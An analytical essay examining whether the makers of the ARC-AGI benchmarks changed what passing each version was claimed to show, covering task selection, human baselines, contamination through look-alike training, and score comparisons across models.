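In a Bluesky post on 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-1 "was designed as the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". He said that failing it meant a near-total inability to cope with unfamiliar situations, while passing it showed little more than that a system had above zero fluid intelligence.

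The makers had presented the puzzles as simple before anybody passed, so part of this was not new. In June Chollet had told Patel that even a five-year-old could solve over half of the tasks, and the update of 12 June had called the benchmark a "minimal reproduction of general intelligence". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, later told Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that Chollet had built "the minimum viable version" of a test of generalization.

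ARC's makers had changed how much they said a pass would reveal. In 2019 Chollet described many of the tasks as "intellectually challenging" and the whole test as a measure of general fluid intelligence. In the June interview he called ARC, among other things, a "measure of how close we are to AGI", and the update expressed the hope that it would become a "trusted public barometer" of progress. The January description is largely incompatible with that hope, because a test that shows only whether a system has any fluid intelligence at all cannot also show how close the system is to a person.

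On ARC-AGI-1, the makers never went back on a promise that a pass would be AGI, but they did narrow what a pass meant. They had first expected a solver to have nearly the range of human thought, and later only some fluid intelligence. The clearest statement of the smaller claim came less than three weeks after o3 passed. Chollet was entitled to revise his view, since he had called the larger claim speculative and said that results would test it. But he presented the revised view as the original one by writing that the benchmark had been designed as the most basic test possible, when he could have written that the speculation had failed. This is the best evidence for the charge in all the makers' statements about passing.

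### The weaker promise attached to ARC-AGI-2

By the time the second version appeared, the makers had made clear that it would not be the last. In December 2024 they had already begun work on a third version in a completely different format. In the post announcing that it would become a foundation, ARC Prize said that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between people and machines "towards zero". This implied that passing version 2 would not prove a system was AGI. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum post about one of his talks, likewise says that high scores on these benchmarks do not show that a system is AGI.

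ARC Prize's launch post said that to beat the second version, a system must demonstrate "both a high level of adaptability and high efficiency". It didn't say how high either had to be, or how the required adaptability compared with a person's.

When the third version came out in March 2026, the best models were closing in on 90% on the second, according to Push to Talk. ARC Prize wrote in its announcement that current models could follow instructions but could not yet "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". In 2024 the makers had credited o3 with adapting to unfamiliar tasks, and in 2025 they had said that a pass would show a high level of adaptability. Now they described genuine adaptation as still to come. They can reply that exploring a game without instructions is a different and harder ability than working out a rule from examples. That is true, but they used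 forms of the word "adapt" for all of these abilities. Their position on AGI stayed the same for this version, but they never defined what a pass would show clearly enough for anyone to tell whether that had changed.

### The third version and GPT-6 Astra

The announcement of ARC-AGI-3 reported a human score of 100% and an AI score of 0.26%. In his interview with Push to Talk, Kamradt concluded that since people could do these problems and AI could not, "we don't have AGI". His conclusion follows if any AGI would pass the test.

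Some of the press coverage went further. In April 2026 Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, the new test "will warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives", and compared it to a canary in a coal mine. If passing is a necessary condition for AGI, every AGI will pass, but a lesser system might pass too. Readers of the report would probably have expected a warning only when AGI had arrived. The report attributes a weaker claim to Chollet himself, that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

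Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, stated the logic correctly in the same piece as Kamradt. He said that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI, but that while the benchmark was unsolved, one could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. He personally predicted that only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would saturate it, and that no big laboratory would do so just by spending money and using computing power. He thought the winning idea might shape AGI systems for the next decade.

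OpenAI's Astra saturated the benchmark about five months after the benchmark's release. ARC Prize called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and said Astra had met the standard of building working models of unfamiliar environments and reaching goals without instructions. It declined to call Astra AGI, and said it had made clear at the launch that saturation would not prove AGI. The short launch announcement does not include that warning, but Donkers gave it in his interview, while scores were still close to zero.

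The makers could have made a stronger argument, that Astra was not AGI because it had failed a condition they consider necessary. They say that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the plain harness, and Astra had scored only 62.7% that way. They relied on the caveat instead, which commits them to saying that a later model is not AGI even if it gets full marks with the plain harness.

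Their claim about AGI therefore stayed the same for the third version, and they gave Astra most of the credit that a pass was supposed to earn. They did slightly narrow what they said a pass proved, pointing out after the result that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. The games already had these limits in March, but the announcement then referred to unfamiliar situations without any such qualification.

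## The makers' case that each version finds a remaining human–AI gap

The makers mainly reply to the goalpost charge that the goal has always been human learning ability, and that each version tests a part of it that AI has yet to reach. They therefore call the residual gap between humans and AI "definitionally a moving target" in *ARC-AGI-3* and say that new versions become necessary as AI improves.

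### The residual-gap argument

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A system is AGI only if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
2. The residual gap is whatever people can learn and current AI cannot, or can learn only less efficiently.
3. As AI improves, part of the gap closes, and a test built around that part stops measuring anything.
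4. Each time AI has passed a version, some of the gap has remained.
5. The tasks in the next version fall within what remained, so AI fails them because it learns less well than people do.
6. Therefore the makers need a new version after each pass, and AI's failure on it shows that AI is not yet AGI.

The word "definitionally" is fair for premises 2 and 3. The gap between humans and AI can shrink while the human standard stays fixed, so nobody who accepts the definition of AGI can fairly complain that the makers keep measuring what is left. But the definition does not guarantee that any gap remains after AI passes a particular version, or that a particular set of puzzles falls within that gap.

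The makers seem to take for granted that some gap between humans and AI will outlast ARC-AGI-3. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop, reports that the foundation had already started on a fourth version and planned a fifth when every leading model scored under 1% on the third. That is sensible planning if they are right, but they had not yet seen what a system that passed the third version would be unable to do.

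The argument depends most on premise 5, that AI fails the new tasks because it learns less well than people. AI might fail for other reasons, such as an awkward format, a harsh scoring rule, or tasks picked because current models happen to fail them. If one of those explains a low score, the score does not show a gap in learning. Premise 4 would then be weaker too, because the low score is the makers' main evidence that some of the gap remained.

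One way to check is to look at what models can do outside the puzzles. If a version detects a missing ability, models that gain it should also become able to do other things, and anyone who understood what was missing should be able to name some of those things beforehand. ARC Prize claimed to have done this when it announced ARC-AGI-3, writing that the earlier benchmarks had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents". Predicting breakthroughs is a much bigger achievement than tracking them, and the record for the two is quite different.

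### ARC-AGI-1 and reasoning models

Ordinary language models' poor scores on ARC-AGI-1 are the best evidence that it measured something real. Between 2019 and 2024, developers raised scores on most benchmarks with more training data and computing power, but ARC scores rose little. GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model from OpenAI, scored only 10.3% in ARC Prize's March 2025 figures, far below o3-preview. Chollet had attributed such low scores to a lack of learning during the test as early as June 2024, so the makers had identified the deficit before OpenAI's reasoning models partly remedied it.

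They also claimed, in the same March 2025 post, that ARC-AGI-1 was "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" when AI moved beyond pure memorization, in late 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the results for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which was released in September 2024, three months before o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published almost immediately afterward, reported that it scored 21.2% on the public tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic, scored 21% in about a tenth of the time. On the hidden tasks, o1-preview scored 18% and Sonnet scored 14%. Yet o1 had done impressively on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. So the advance brought by reasoning models was visible in mathematics and programming results while the first of these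 models was still about level with Sonnet on ARC.

The makers explained the mismatch by arguing that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. It would do well where it could reuse a familiar pattern of reasoning and struggle where it had to invent one. If so, o1's mathematics scores were a false sign of adaptation, and ARC correctly detected adaptation only with o3. The makers may be right, but their explanation assumes that ARC measures adaptation and AIME does not, so it cannot also prove that ARC detected adaptation at the right time.

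The makers also did not foresee o3. The September post said that o1's method "genuinely unlocks greater generalization" but would remain limited, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. When o3 followed in December, ARC Prize called the result "surprising". They had predicted which ability was missing, but not that OpenAI would soon supply it, or that it would use a reasoning model to do so.

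Even after o3, reasoning models did not always score much higher than other models. The March 2025 figures put R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, barely above Sonnet's score the previous autumn.

### ARC-AGI-2 and coding agents

*ARC-AGI-3* treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that models had become good at reasoning, and says that this ability made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex a commercial success. These agents are language models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop said in the interview that ARC-AGI-2 saturated when models gained agentic coding abilities in November and December 2025. He argued that ARC identifies gaps before closing them becomes economically useful.

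The makers appear to have drawn this link afterwards. Their launch post for ARC-AGI-2 named the weaknesses of reasoning models that the new tasks targeted, such as trouble with interacting rules. It did not mention coding agents or any other work that models could do once they overcame these weaknesses. In December 2025, when Knoop later said the shift was happening, ARC Prize (2025) published a long review of the year that presented the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly proposes, checks and improves a solution, as the main development. The review did not mention coding agents either.

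Knoop's dates are also too early. In the same review, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and a more elaborate system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, neither of which is close to saturation.

The puzzles and the coding are still plausibly connected. The makers say reasoning models can automate any kind of task that their training data covers well and whose answers can be checked exactly. ARC puzzles and much of programming fit this description. So do competition mathematics and competitive programming, and in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a leading university programming contest. These results are independent of ARC and support the view that ARC-AGI-2 tracked a real advance, but they also suggest that many other tests did too. Almost any hard test with checkable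 answers would have shown rapid progress in 2025, so the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is weak evidence that this benchmark revealed a gap the others missed.

The connection also disappears when somebody builds a system specifically for ARC. ARC Prize's technical report on the 2025 competition describes a network called the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is far fewer than commercial models have. It scored more than four times as high as GPT-4.5, but it can't write an essay or fix a program. The makers accept that specialised systems show little about general ability, and they say the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard will discount gains that come from targeting the test. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that anyone reading a score has to know how the developer trained the model, which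 usually only the developer knows.

### ARC-AGI-3 and exploration without instructions

The makers said in advance what a rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would mean. Chollet said that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop expected the benchmark to show when agents could work in open-ended domains that nobody had prepared them for.

The improvement was rapid. If the forecasts were right, agents built on the models that now score near 100% should be much better than earlier agents at many kinds of unfamiliar work. The makers' report on Astra does not show this. ARC Prize called the model a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but its evidence was Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3. It cited no outside measure that had improved over the same period.

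The forecast was also too vague to check easily, because the makers didn't say how much better agents should become, at what, or by when. If they had predicted, for example, that a model scoring above 90% would learn unfamiliar office software without a manual about as quickly as a new employee, anyone could now test it. The ARC-AGI-3 forecast is the only one of the three that clearly came before the event, and it remains unconfirmed.

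### How well the versions tell models apart

A more modest reason for a new version is that it can distinguish between models that score similarly on the old one. The results ARC Prize had published by late November 2026 include some striking examples.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
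| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-1, 11 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, and 69 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small ties with Sonnet on ARC-AGI-1 and scores slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2, but scores near zero on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would conclude that the three models were about equally capable.

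GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet 5.5 by nearly nine points on ARC-AGI-2 but trails it by about 65 on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-3's games only demanded more of the ability that the earlier grid puzzles test, GPT-5.6 would probably lead on both. The reversal suggests that ARC-AGI-3 measures something the earlier versions did not, which the makers need for premise 5. That could be skill at exploring, but it could also be better management of a long memory or practice on similar games.

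The scoring method exaggerates the contrast. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that the scores are not comparable with those on earlier versions, because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human to AI actions. A model that finishes every level in twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Squaring can't explain the whole contrast, though. Under the rules in the makers' paper, a run on a level ends once the model has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level would score at least 4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26%, so it must have failed to finish some levels.

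The other feature is the harness, which made a large difference to Astra's score. The results page does not name the harness, so some of the 69-point gap between DeepSeek's model and Sonnet may come from different test conditions.

### The comparison across versions by Vahdati and colleagues

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the benchmarks. Its headline comparison shows AI scores falling from 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on ARC-AGI-3, while human scores stay near the top. The first two AI scores are Claude Opus 4.6's, but the 13% is from StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen. It played an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, with only three hidden games. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the full benchmark, so its scores fell more steeply than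 the survey's comparison suggests.

Vahdati and colleagues conclude that every type of approach loses between half and two-thirds of its score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. They attribute this to "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", meaning that AI cannot reliably combine steps it knows into sequences it has not seen. They say that tasks need 1.3 steps on average in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2, with no other systematic difference. If the number of steps were the only difference, the drop would strongly support the makers' case, because it would isolate a single missing ability. But the makers also removed tasks that had been solved by brute force and designed new ones to challenge reasoning models.

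The drop in the survey's data also varies by system. The winning competition entries, which ran on limited computing power, lost 70–77% of their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 53%, its successor Opus 4.6 lost 26%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think lost 12%. The trend continues on the results page, where GPT-6.2 loses about 3%. Weaker models' scores still drop sharply. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scores 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

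A limitation that the best models overcome within about a year and a half is not very fundamental, which weakens the survey's conclusion. The makers argue that each gap is real at the start and closes as AI improves, so the quick progress helps their case, but only if the models closed the gap by learning better. Vahdati and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because their training was aimed at the benchmark.

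### Training on look-alike tasks

The makers also replace a version because they believe that models have practised on puzzles so similar to the hidden ones that a high score no longer shows an ability to adapt.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could happen without anyone leaking a hidden task. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating the process can produce millions of puzzles. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the model will have trained on puzzles similar to most of them and will have little left to work out during the test.

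Practice of this kind does raise scores. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues say it needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. That result also suggests that scores depend on more than practice, because so much of it took a small model only to 24%, while large commercial models now score above 90%. But the developers of those models could pay for far more practice, so the comparison is not conclusive.

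The makers' published evidence that commercial models have trained on ARC material is one line from a model's reasoning. ARC Prize found it while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The foundation sends each grid to a model as rows of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor any colours, which appear only in the pictures that people see. Gemini nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. The makers inferred that its training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the format from the digits alone.

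The inference about the format is sound, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and contestants have published programs and papers about them, so a model trained on ordinary web pages could learn ARC's colour code without practising on synthetic puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green does not help it find the rule in a puzzle it has never seen. A better test would be to disguise the hidden tasks, for instance by swapping the digits for unfamiliar symbols, and see how far the scores fell.

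ARC's makers are candid about most of this. They wrote that they could not tell whether the overlap was incidental or intentional, and in their technical report they say they "cannot precisely quantify" how much it helps. They raised the problem in December 2025, when the best system had 54% on ARC-AGI-2, so they were not inventing an excuse after a system had passed that version. They also changed the design in response. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, compared with roughly ten public tasks for every private one in ARC-AGI-2, and its private games deliberately use different mechanics. When Astra came close to a perfect score, the makers did not suggest that it had trained on look-alike games.

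But this second reason weakens the first. The makers cite ARC-AGI-2 scores as precise confirmation of better reasoning, and in the same paper they say that training on look-alike tasks may have removed much of the need to adapt during the test. If the effect is large, the scores are poor evidence of better reasoning, and ARC-AGI-2 cannot have tracked the rise of coding agents very precisely. If it is small, the makers have little reason to retire a benchmark because of it. They do not know how large the effect is, so they should not rely heavily on either claim.

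### The failed prediction about action efficiency

The makers wrongly expected one part of the gap to last. A player who needs few actions in an unfamiliar game has learned from little experience. In their paper, the makers acknowledge that efficiency could also mean using less time, data or computing power, but they make what they call the "opinionated decision" to fold all of these into the number of actions. In its December 2025 review, the foundation equated action efficiency with learning efficiency.

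In its report on Astra, ARC Prize said that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to "remain a dividing line between humans and AI", since even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. But Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck did not make the comparison easier for Astra. Astra did have the harness with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force programs, but that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

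The March paper already contained a hint of this. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a reasoning model solve all three public games then available, in about as many actions as people needed. The makers had some reason to discount the result, because researchers who build a harness around known games can put their own knowledge of those games into it. Still, it showed that a model that understood a game could play it without wasting moves.

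This matters because "as efficiently as a human can" is half of the makers' definition of AGI. An AI met that half within these games, by the measure the makers had chosen beforehand. They could have disputed the result by pointing to other kinds of efficiency. Astra's run at its highest setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one solved. Counting actions also leaves out how long a model thinks between moves. ARC Prize published the cost comparison but did not use it to deny the result, and wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency. The goalpost charge would be justified if the makers now said that cost had been the real test all along.

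The failure is evidence against the makers' ability to predict where AI will fall short. It also shows that a specific claim about the gap can turn out false, and the makers themselves published the evidence against theirs.

ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Such tests would break with the earlier versions, which used tasks that ordinary people could do without training. Few people could improve an AI system in a single test session. A benchmark of self-improvement might still be valuable, but if people also fail it, a low AI score will not show a gap between AI and people.

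## How tasks are chosen, and whether the choice creates the gap

A test-maker can create a gap between people and AI just by choosing which questions to keep. Suppose he writes 1,000 puzzles, of which people can solve 900, and an AI system solves 880 of those 900, or 97.8%. If he discards the 880 and builds his test from the other 20, people score 100% and the AI scores 0%. Both scores are accurate, but anyone who sees only the test will think the AI can't solve this kind of puzzle, when it solved nearly all the ones that people could.

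A score on a test built this way does not measure how capable the AI is overall. A far weaker system that solved only 90 of the 900 would also get 0% on a test made from its own failures. People in online discussions have called ARC-AGI-3 an adversarial benchmark aimed at current language models. Whether the example fits ARC-AGI depends on how the makers accepted tasks, especially whether they dropped any because an AI had solved them.

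### How a puzzle got into ARC-AGI-2

The makers prepared more puzzles than they needed because testing a few extra on people costs little. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, 407 people tried the puzzles in 90-minute sessions. Each puzzle has one or more test grids to fill in. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The makers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its grids within two tries, the same number AI systems get.

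Reviewers then compared the remaining puzzles side by side. They treated two puzzles as duplicates if they judged that one program would probably solve both. They divided the evaluation puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets on which people's average scores differed by no more than one percentage point.

The makers put puzzles that most people solved easily into the public training set, which does not count towards a score. The scored puzzles are therefore harder for people than the accepted puzzles as a whole. This probably lowers AI scores too, even if nobody looked at AI results while sorting the puzzles.

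### How a game got into ARC-AGI-3

Kamradt told Push to Talk that each game went through four stages. A developer first wrote half a page describing the idea, which everyone on the team could criticise, and then built a prototype for colleagues to play. In the third stage, ten people who had never seen the game tried it at a testing centre in San Francisco. If at least two of them finished every level, the game moved to the last stage, "done". Otherwise it went back to the developer, who could watch recordings to see where players got stuck.

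Games also had to be new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical check that treats two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The check catches near copies, but games that pass it can still have a lot in common. If each game needs 100 lines of code on its own, the pair fails only if one program can solve both in 100 lines or fewer. A pair that needs a 120-line program would pass, although the two solutions would share most of their code.

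The makers also wanted to prevent players from winning by luck. They had a program choose actions at random, up to a million times, and required that it never beat any level after the first. A second program mapped the situations a game can reach and estimated how often random play would win, which they capped at once in 10,000 tries. This cap presumably applies only to levels after the first, because the makers write elsewhere in the paper that lucky wins are acceptable on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. Their own example of the method is the first level of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries, far more often than the cap allows.

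ARC-AGI's makers had good reason to worry that agents could win by luck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported that some of the trial games were vulnerable to random search and said the foundation would make later ones more resistant. The best agent in that trial, StochasticGoose, took about 256,000 actions to finish 18 levels. The makers still kept all three public trial games in the final public set.

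In total, they tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135.

### What the two-person rule lets in

The two-person rule shows that a task is possible for people, which is weaker than showing that it is easy. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some puzzles which only one person in nine can solve will get two solvers by chance. Games can pass by chance too. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten players finish it is about 26%. The developer can also revise a game that fails and have it tested again.

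The 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* varied widely in difficulty. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. Yet the makers intended the public games to be easier than the private ones.

The human score of 100% therefore results from the selection, as in the example of the 1,000 puzzles, where the test-maker leaves out the 100 that people could not solve. The LessWrong post counts more than 300 ARC-AGI-2 candidates that fewer than two people solved. Removing them is reasonable, since the makers want to compare AI with what people can do. But it means that, in the contrast between 100% for people and nearly zero for AI, the 100% was guaranteed before any AI took the test.

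### Whether the makers dropped tasks that AI could solve

| Reason to drop or rework a candidate | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two people solved it | Yes | Yes |
| It was too similar to another task | Yes | Yes, or to an existing video game |
| A program could solve it by brute force or luck | Yes, if a 2020 competition entry had solved it | Yes, if random play won too often |
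| A leading AI model solved it | No such rule in the makers' accounts | No such rule in the makers' accounts |

The choice of tasks plainly does create a gap for brute-force programs. ARC Prize says that for ARC-AGI-2 it removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry in the 2020 competition had solved. That is adversarial selection, although against programs that nobody considers intelligent. The removal guarantees that those programs will do badly on the remaining old tasks, but not on new ones, and the makers put most of the new tasks in the hidden sets. So the removal probably doesn't fully explain the 2020 winner's score of 1.6% on the hidden tasks.

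Removing the brute-forced tasks can explain only part of o3's fall. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the private tasks. Suppose they would also have solved 49 of the 100 hidden tasks on which o3-preview scored 75.7% in its cheaper setting. Removing those would leave 51. The model failed about 24 of the 100, so even if all 24 were among the remaining 51, it would still solve 27, or a little over half. But ARC Prize estimated the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%, based on tasks carried over from the first version.

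If that estimate reflects o3-preview's results on the carried-over tasks, those tasks were not a random sample of the ones the 2020 programs had left unsolved. The makers may have chosen them by looking at o3's failures. Or they may have chosen the most complicated puzzles, or moved the easy ones to the training set after human testing, and either would lower o3's score even if nobody looked at its results. They probably didn't exclude every task o3 had solved, because the estimate would then have been zero, and it was as high as 15–20% for the expensive setting. ARC Prize did not say how many tasks it had carried over, so the estimate may depend on only a few.

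The makers' accounts leave other questions unanswered. On its *ARC-AGI-2* page, the foundation writes that it calibrated the evaluation sets with human testing "and existing AI testing", but it doesn't explain the AI testing. Calibration here means making the sets equally hard, so the makers may have used the AI results only to divide tasks they had already accepted among the sets. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the makers call the private games significantly harder for AI than the public ones, but it is unclear whether they measured this or expected it.

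The evidence against a hidden filter is better for ARC-AGI-3. When Kamradt described the four stages to Push to Talk, the only reason he gave for reworking a finished prototype was that people could not beat it. The makers also kept the public game tr87, although Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a variant of it with Duke University's harness and 0% without the harness. A filter that kept only games that defeated the best models under all conditions would have removed tr87.

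The number of rejected games also limits how much a filter could have hidden. Even if models could finish all 279 candidates the makers dropped and none of the 135 they kept, the models would have finished only 67% of the candidates, well short of the 97.8% in the example. The true figure must be lower, since the makers dropped some of those games because people could not finish them. But this limit covers only games that reached human testing, not ideas the team rejected on paper or kinds of game nobody proposed because they seemed too easy for a machine.

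### Research on tests built from failures

Other researchers have openly built tests from AI failures to make the tests harder. The Dynabench project, described in 2021, asked people to write questions that would fool a current model but that another person could answer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied an automatic method that filters an existing set of questions, keeping those that are hard for a chosen model. The study then tested 18 models on the remaining questions.

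The filtered tests were harder, especially for models built on the same base model as the filter. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, particularly when the filter was a strong model. The questions that survived also tended to be ones whose answers people disagreed about.

Filtering tasks against one model is unfair to related models, so a hidden filter in ARC-AGI could show up as low scores for one group of models. If the makers had filtered ARC-AGI-2 with o3-preview, that model should have done unusually badly compared with other systems. But its estimated 4% was the highest AI score among the cheaper runs at launch. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.50% at release, so no company's model stands out as the target. This is weak evidence against a filter, because scores so close to zero hardly differ, and a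 filter that used several models would leave no outlier.

A more practical worry is that some questions may have more than one good answer. A filter that keeps every question a model gets "wrong" also keeps those where the model's answer was as good as the official one. The LessWrong author suspected that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had several valid answers, and noted that the makers allow two tries partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. But by the time the author updated the post, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached 85%, so at most about 15% of the hidden puzzles can have had answers that a good solver couldn't find in two tries.

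In 2022, Samuel Bowman, who studies language models, warned researchers against describing AI failures in a way that makes systems look weaker than they are, which he called "underclaiming". A test made only of tasks that AI systems fail encourages this mistake, even when each failure is real.

### Choosing failures and aiming at a weakness

The makers did study AI failures before they finished ARC-AGI-2, and how they used those failures matters. A test-maker can run a model on finished puzzles and keep only the ones it gets wrong, which settles the model's score in advance. A test-maker can also start with a guess about a weakness, write puzzles that test for it, and keep all those that people can solve. The model may then do well, which would show that the guess was wrong.

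ARC Prize's launch post mostly describes guesses of this sort. For example, when a shape stood for something else, reasoning models checked it for symmetry and tried mirroring it, but did not treat it as a symbol. The makers wrote new puzzles that targeted this and the other weaknesses they had found. No leading reasoning system had solved the three examples in the post, but a writer would naturally choose such examples however the other puzzles were chosen.

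Designing tasks to target a weakness is fairer than keeping only the tasks that systems were seen to fail, but it can still make a score fall sharply. Vahdati and colleagues report that over 90% of systems solved the simplest tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The success rate was 40–60% on tasks about moving or turning objects, and under 10% on those that needed several steps of abstract reasoning. On a hypothetical test with 40 simple tasks, 40 object tasks and 20 multi-step ones, a system that solved 95%, 50% and 5% of them would score 59% overall. If the next version contained only multi-step tasks, the same system would score 5%. Its score would fall because the mix of tasks had changed, even though it was as capable as before and nobody had removed a puzzle because a machine solved it.

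Such a fall is still informative. The 5% accurately measures how the system does on multi-step puzzles, which a score on 20 hand-picked failures would not, but it doesn't measure performance on puzzles in general. The selection problem in the example of the 1,000 puzzles can also arise with kinds of task, since a designer who knows fifty kinds that people can manage will choose the two or three he expects AI to fail.

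The makers say openly that they look for problems that are feasible for people but hard for AI. Kamradt (2025) described this as the foundation's approach in *Measuring AGI*, and he told Scientific American that ARC-AGI-2 went further in that direction than the first version.

### Whether a general learner could have such failures

The makers' reply is that passing is a necessary condition for AGI. If so, most of this is irrelevant, because even 20 failures out of 900 are enough to show that a system isn't AGI, however they were found. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to disprove a general claim can look for a counterexample where he expects to find one, rather than testing numbers at random.

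The reply is valid under the makers' definition of AGI. But if it is about general intelligence in the ordinary sense, it would imply that people lack general intelligence, because they have such failures too. A player from the ARC-AGI-3 sessions would score 0% on a test made up only of the games he failed to finish. Other people finished those games, so they are humanly possible, but no one would conclude that the player lacks general intelligence.

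A better reply is based on how widespread the failures are and what they have in common. Twenty unrelated mistakes in 900 puzzles could be carelessness or bad luck, though if they were only luck, the system would solve nearly all of those puzzles on a second run. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the results at ARC-AGI-3's release, when the best models from four companies scored almost nothing on 55 hidden games. The makers had checked those games for similarity and apparently had not filtered them by AI results.

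Kamradt's account of the early failures also suggests a common cause. He told Push to Talk that models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man, and couldn't correct the mistake. This is a real weakness in a learner, and the one the makers were looking for. The low scores of March 2026 are therefore good evidence that the models of the time were bad at learning unfamiliar games of this kind.

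The scores don't measure how often those models failed at things people can learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* suggests a broad reading of the results. It calls the games a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real-world tasks make the same demands. But the models that scored under 1% on the games were already writing software for paying customers, which also involves ambiguity and planning. Kamradt attributed this to developers training the models very heavily for programming. If he is right, a model's failure rate depends greatly on which tasks its developers prepared it for, and a score on games chosen to be unlike anything it was trained on will be close to the worst case.

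## Changes to the pass mark, the human baseline and the test conditions

Test-makers can make a test harder to pass without changing the tasks by requiring a higher score, comparing AI with people who perform better, or limiting its tools and budget. ARC-AGI's makers have changed all three kinds of rule. They mostly raised the standard with each new version, but when they changed the rules of an existing version, they nearly always made it easier for AI to pass.

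| Rule | Earlier | Later | Effect on a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for the grand prize | 85% (versions 1 and 2) | 100% (version 3) | Harder |
| Time a person needs for one task | About 30 seconds (version 1) | About 300 seconds (version 2) | Harder |
| What earns credit | A correct answer (versions 1 and 2) | A finished level, with less credit for extra actions (version 3) | Harder |
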